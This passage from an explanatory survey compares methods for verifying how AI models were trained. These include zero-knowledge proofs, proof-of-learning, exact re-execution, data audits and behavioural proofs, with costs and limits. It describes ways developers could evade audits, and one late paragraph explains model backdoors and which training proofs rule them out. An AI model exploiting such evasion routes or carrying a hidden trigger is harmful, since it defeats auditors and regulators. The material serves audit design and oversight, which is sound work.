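These times exclude commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues describe them as commitments to the intermediate computations, which change at every step. For the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, proving and committing together took over 13 minutes. The prover allocated up to 3.9 TB of memory over a step, and the work fit on one chip only because the prover processed the layers one at a time.

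VeriLoRA produces a set of proofs for each step and does not merge them. Verification takes up to 3.7 seconds per step, so checking 1,000 steps could take about an hour. According to Xia and colleagues, a newer system called VFT proves a LoRA step in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four chips with 80 GB each, and can fold the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

| System | What it proves in one iteration | Proving time | Hardware | Coverage of a whole run |
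|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, published version | Full update, 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | – | One proof of constant size |
| zkDL | Full update, 10 million parameters, batch of 64 | Under 1 s | Graphics chip | Stacks an agreed number of updates |
| SUMMER | Full update of a recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70.1 s | – | One proof of constant size |
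| VeriLoRA | LoRA update, 13 billion parameters, batch of 1 | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | One A100, 80 GB | Separate proofs for each step |
| VFT | LoRA update | 16.8–31.2 s | Two to four 80 GB chips | Can fold steps into one proof |

### Frontier scale

Governments may want to verify training runs much larger than any in these tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It describes six approaches: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

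*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues for an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs of training have an overhead of about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving one second of training would take nearly six days on the same hardware, and proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Kaizen's benchmark makes the estimate plausible. A modern graphics chip probably needs around 10 milliseconds to run one training iteration of a network as small as the test model, which would make the 15 minutes needed to prove that iteration about 90,000 times as long. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes another design for verifying AI computation, which relies mainly on repeating selected computations in isolated facilities and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative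 "plan B" in case they mature.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the obstacle comes from how existing systems work and that a different design could avoid it. Besides the cost, they object that proofs in a finite field certify a different computation from the one the chips ran. Addition in a finite field gives the same answer in any order, but large models usually train in floating-point formats such as BF16, where rounding can make the order matter. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding 1 twice leaves 256 unchanged. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. A graphics chip splits long sums among many threads, whose order can vary.

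Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this mismatch between the proof and the chips for proving a model's output, but not for showing an auditor which operations the chips performed. Their objection is weaker if a developer trains in fixed-point arithmetic from the start, as Kaizen requires, but frontier developers would then have to give up the number formats their chips handle fastest.

The alternative proposal leaves training in floating point and proves only selected steps:

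1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the developer fixes the order of operations so that a repeated step gives identical bits. At every step, the chips also hash six tables of values per layer and publish the results, while a device on the network records hashes of the data passing between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps at random after the developer can no longer change the published hashes.
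4. The developer runs each chosen step again and proves that its values match the hashes. The proof also checks a random sample of the BF16 operations.

For the last stage, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs) with added components for floating-point operations. The developer would also store recent weights. One copy of the weights for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes 810 GB, so storing them for 100 steps would take 81 TB.

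They estimate that these changes would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run at that scale. Most of this comes from fixing the order of operations. They put that overhead at 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384. The hashing would add another 0.5 to 1.5%, assuming optimised software.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the estimate of 500,000 times, but the two figures measure different things, because the 2 to 10% covers only the changes to training and excludes proof generation. The guarantee is also weaker than that of a Kaizen proof, which covers every iteration. An auditor who checked 300 random steps out of a million would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false step if the developer had falsified 1% of them, but only a 0.03%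 chance if the developer had falsified a single step.

Nobody has built the proposed system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. One involves tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a layer across several chips. Existing methods for making its communication repeatable lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Frontier developers increasingly rely on both.

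## What a valid proof shows, compared with proof-of-learning

The idea of checking only selected steps of a training run predates Kaizen and originally involved no zero-knowledge proof. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a developer keep a record of training from which an auditor can repeat any part. This was intended for settling who owns a model after a theft and for checking the work of outside machines that do part of the training.

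### Re-running selected steps

Proof-of-learning works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The auditor tests whether the starting weights look random. Developers draw fresh weights from a few well-known distributions, so a statistical test can tell them from trained ones.
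4. For each pass through the data, the auditor picks the few intervals in which the weights changed most. It loads the saved weights from the start of each interval and repeats the k steps.
5. The auditor accepts an interval if d(W'ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ. Here W' is the auditor's result, W is the developer's saved weights, d measures the distance between them, and δ is a tolerance.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a record as valid only if every step in it passes such a test. An auditor who repeats a few intervals therefore checks only a sample of the steps.

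The tolerance is necessary because graphics chips add small rounding differences that grow over time. Jia and colleagues trained a small image network twice with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The final models were 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When the researchers repeated single steps from saved weights, the difference was only 0.1%. Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced the 96% to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

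Proof-of-learning adds very little work for the developer. Many developers already save their weights once per pass over the training data, and Jia and colleagues found that this was often enough. The auditor has to do more work when weights are saved less often, because each check then covers more training steps.

The auditor also sees much of the data. If a run makes E passes of S steps each, and the auditor repeats m steps per pass, it will see on average this share of the dataset:

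1 − (1 − m/S)ᴱ

The experiments by Jia and colleagues used 200 passes of 390 steps each. An auditor who repeated one step per pass would see about 40% of the data, and an auditor who repeated ten would see more than 99%.

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments and partial analysis, without a security proof, that forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which has several of the same authors, showed that forgers can succeed with far less computation and concluded that nobody can currently design a provably robust check.

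### Making the repetition exact

The auditor would need no tolerance if its chips reproduced the developer's weights exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, describes how to do this across different types of graphics chip. The developer trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips.

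Rounding removes the difference between two chips' results unless they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If one chip computes 1.4999 and another 1.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 1 and 2. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on an image network with 23 million weights and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of three chip types gave identical weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the developer can't predict which ones, so the logs are large. For the image network, they take up 96 MB per step after compression, or about 75 GB for one pass through CIFAR-10.

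The developer and the auditor each store hashes of their saved weights in a hash tree. If the roots of the two trees differ, the developer and auditor search down the trees for the first saved weights that differ. With 1,024 sets of saved weights, this takes ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between those weights and the set saved just before them.

A dishonest developer could still choose some rounding directions to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding differences change a model much less than reordering the training data does, but they left a full analysis to future work.

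| | Proof-of-learning | Exact repetition | Kaizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the auditor sees | Examples from the repeated steps | All of it | None |
| Weights the auditor sees | The saved ones | All of them | None |
| Basis of security | Experiments, since overturned | At least one honest auditor | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Extra work for the developer | Saving weights and hashes | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus logs | About 15 minutes per iteration for a network with 10 million weights |
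| Work for the auditor | Repeating selected steps | Repeating the run, at 1.3–1.7 times the normal training time | 130 milliseconds |
| Change to training | None | Higher precision and rounding | Fixed-point arithmetic |

Kaizen's circuit requires exact equality at every iteration, so a forger has no tolerance to exploit. It requires far more computation from the developer than proof-of-learning or exact repetition of the training. Exact repetition is currently the better choice for a developer willing to show an auditor everything, while Kaizen is useful when the data or the weights have to stay secret.

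### Biased or stolen data

A Kaizen proof still verifies if the committed dataset is biased or stolen. To prove claims about the dataset's contents, the developer needs a second proof tied to the same commitment.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes its commitments and a proof of training. Later, an auditor can name any function of the committed data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it computed the function correctly. For example, a rights holder could ask whether the dataset contains its works.

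Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that auditing a simple recommender system cost as little as $10 and auditing an image classifier cost $108. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Unlike Kaizen, ZkAudit does not merge its proofs, so the auditor must check more of them for a longer training run, at about 10 milliseconds each.

An audit function detects only the problems the auditor thought to check for. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates training examples to change the model's behaviour. In the insurance case, a model trained on only the permitted fields could still treat some groups unfairly.

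Checking for stolen data is harder because the owner usually can't show its records to the auditor either. Sharma addresses this problem for a bank that suspects a financial-technology company of using its customer records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before the company trains. The company then commits to its training set and proves each step of gradient descent. For every training record, the auditor gets a proof that the record is or is not in the bank's set, without seeing the record.

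In tests on credit-card data, Sharma's protocol flagged every record that came from the bank and no others. Each membership check takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 KB, so a training set of 10,000 records would need 45 seconds and 200 MB. Proving a training step takes up to about 3 seconds. The protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, and the final weights are public.

The membership check also has an unsolved weakness. The training proof uses commitments to the columns of the data table, while the membership check uses commitments to its rows. The protocol doesn't ensure that both sets of commitments are to the same table, so a dishonest company could train on the bank's records and submit different rows for the membership check. The check also detects only exact matches, so a company could evade it by slightly altering each record.

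### A seed picked from many

A proof will also pass verification if the developer chose the seed from among many. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, measured how much choosing the seed can achieve. They trained a logistic regression model on each of five datasets, then trained 1,000 more with different seeds and the same settings. They counted a prediction as confident if the first model gave a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55.

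About 13.4% of the confident predictions on the most sensitive datasets flipped under at least one of the 1,000 seeds, compared with 1.5% on the least sensitive dataset. No single seed flipped all of these predictions. The danger is mainly to individuals, since a developer that wanted to reject a particular applicant could search for a seed that produces a rejection.

The long proving time does little to stop a developer from training many candidates and keeping one, because the developer needs to prove only the run it keeps. If proving takes 90,000 times as long as training, training 1,000 candidates adds only about 1% to the total time.

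Tan and colleagues propose proving something about the final weights instead of the training. Many simple models have a convex loss function, which has no local minimum other than the global one. Developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to keep the weights w small. With this penalty, there is exactly one best set of weights, w*, and the gradients at any two points differ by at least λ times the distance between the points. The gradient at w* is zero, so

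‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

The developer can compute the right-hand side without knowing w*. If the gradient has length 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the weights lie within 0.01 of the optimum. For logistic regression, the predicted probability for an input x then differs from the optimal model's by at most 0.25 · ‖x‖ · 0.01.

Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 models within this distance of the optimum on each dataset, and none of them reversed a confident prediction. The bounds they proved in zero knowledge were all below 0.01. The proofs took between 13 minutes and about 5 hours, depending on the dataset, and longer training does not increase this time. The proof tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number to stay sound despite rounding, so the distance it gives may be too large but never too small.

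However, Tan and colleagues' method needs a convex loss, and they say it cannot be applied to the networks that Kaizen targets. A deep network's loss generally has many minima, and a small gradient does not show which one the developer reached or how the developer chose it.

For those networks, the auditor could supply the seed, but with several auditors the developer would have to train a separate model for each. The developer could derive the seed by hashing its data commitment, but it could try many commitments to the same data until one gave a result it liked. A public source of randomness avoids both problems if the developer registers one commitment to its data and settings before the source publishes the seed. ZkAudit uses such a source to set the order of the examples. Tan and colleagues object that this makes training depend on an outside party that everyone must trust.

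### Training before or after the proof

If the developer trains the model further after producing a proof, the proof remains valid for the old weights. The new weights don't match the commitment, but an auditor who holds only the commitment can't detect the change. A developer could therefore prove that it trained a model on approved data, then fine-tune the model on other data.

Whenever the developer updates the model, the auditor should require a proof for the new weights. With Kaizen, the developer can extend the existing proof to those weights, as long as the extra training also uses the kind of gradient descent that the circuit covers.

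Training before the proof starts causes a similar problem. A thief could use a stolen model as the starting weights, run one iteration on their own data and produce a valid proof of that iteration. Jia and colleagues considered this attack on proof-of-learning and test the starting weights to catch it. In their experiments, the test detected that the weights were no longer fresh after an average of seven updates to one network and after a single update to another.

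A Kaizen auditor can get a stronger guarantee by requiring the circuit to derive the starting weights from the agreed seed. If the developer starts from an existing model, that model must either have its own proof or be a public model the auditor accepts.

### A different model in use

The training proof remains valid even if the developer serves customers a different model. To rule this out, the developer must also prove that each answer came from the committed weights. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can instead recompute the commitment and inspect the server, but the developer could switch models after the inspection.

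Proving every answer would take a lot of computation for a large model. To reduce this, customers could keep signed copies of their answers, and the auditor could pick some at random and demand proofs. The developer would not know in advance which answers it had to prove, so the auditor would probably detect widespread substitution but could miss a few substituted answers.

### Claims a regulator might check

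Regulators may want to know which data a developer used or left out. A Kaizen proof combined with a proof about the dataset can show that a particular record was not in the committed data. It can't show that the record had no influence on the model, because the developer might have trained another model on the record and used that model's outputs as training data. A rule against using certain data would need to cover such indirect use, and the developer would have to prove where any synthetic examples came from.

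Kaizen is best suited to showing which training procedure the developer followed, because its proof covers every iteration. A regulator could require a specific procedure, and a developer that skipped part of it could not produce a valid proof.

The proof can also help measure the computation in a training run. An auditor who knows the architecture and the batch size can count the multiplications in one iteration and multiply by the number of iterations. The iteration count must be public, and the starting weights must be freshly initialized, since the developer could otherwise leave out earlier training. The total covers only the run that produced the committed model, so it excludes failed runs, experiments to choose the settings, and computation used to make synthetic data.

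No proof of training can show that a developer has no other runs. The developer decides which runs to prove, and a secret run leaves no trace in the proof of a declared one. To find a secret run, a regulator would need evidence about the hardware, such as the power readings, network taps and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues discuss. Proofs of training could then help account for the chips' known activity. If the declared runs explain only half of what the chips could have done, the regulator can ask about the rest.

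### Proving behaviour instead of history

Some claims about a model concern only what it does, and for these an auditor may not need its training history. zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, proves how a committed language model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor then reveals the test texts.
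4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

This order prevents the developer from training the model on the test. The score can measure the model's average error in predicting the next word, the difference in that error between texts about two groups of people, or how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. The auditor needs new texts for each commitment, because the developer has seen the old ones.

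Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They timed the model's main operations separately on synthetic inputs and added up the results, so a complete proof on real text could take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and roughly half an hour for the largest, but the developer does this only once per model.

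This makes behavioural proofs practical for models more than a thousand times the size of Kaizen's test network. They also work for existing models, whatever training procedure and number format the developer used, although the proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to integers. They are more direct for a claim such as "this model performs equally well for both groups", because the auditor could not tell from even a perfect record of training whether the claim is true.

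Proving how a model was trained is useful because tests can miss backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test. A proof of training rules out a backdoor planted by editing the finished weights, but not one planted through the training data. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading a zkLLMPoT certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

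Tests are also weak evidence about a model's training data. An unusually low error on a text suggests that the model saw it in training, but the text may just be easy to predict. Sharma notes that auditors can't bound the rate of such false alarms unless they have a comparable model that wasn't trained on the text. The bank would therefore need a proof of training to support its accusation. A customer who wants to know whether a model is accurate would do better with a behavioural proof.
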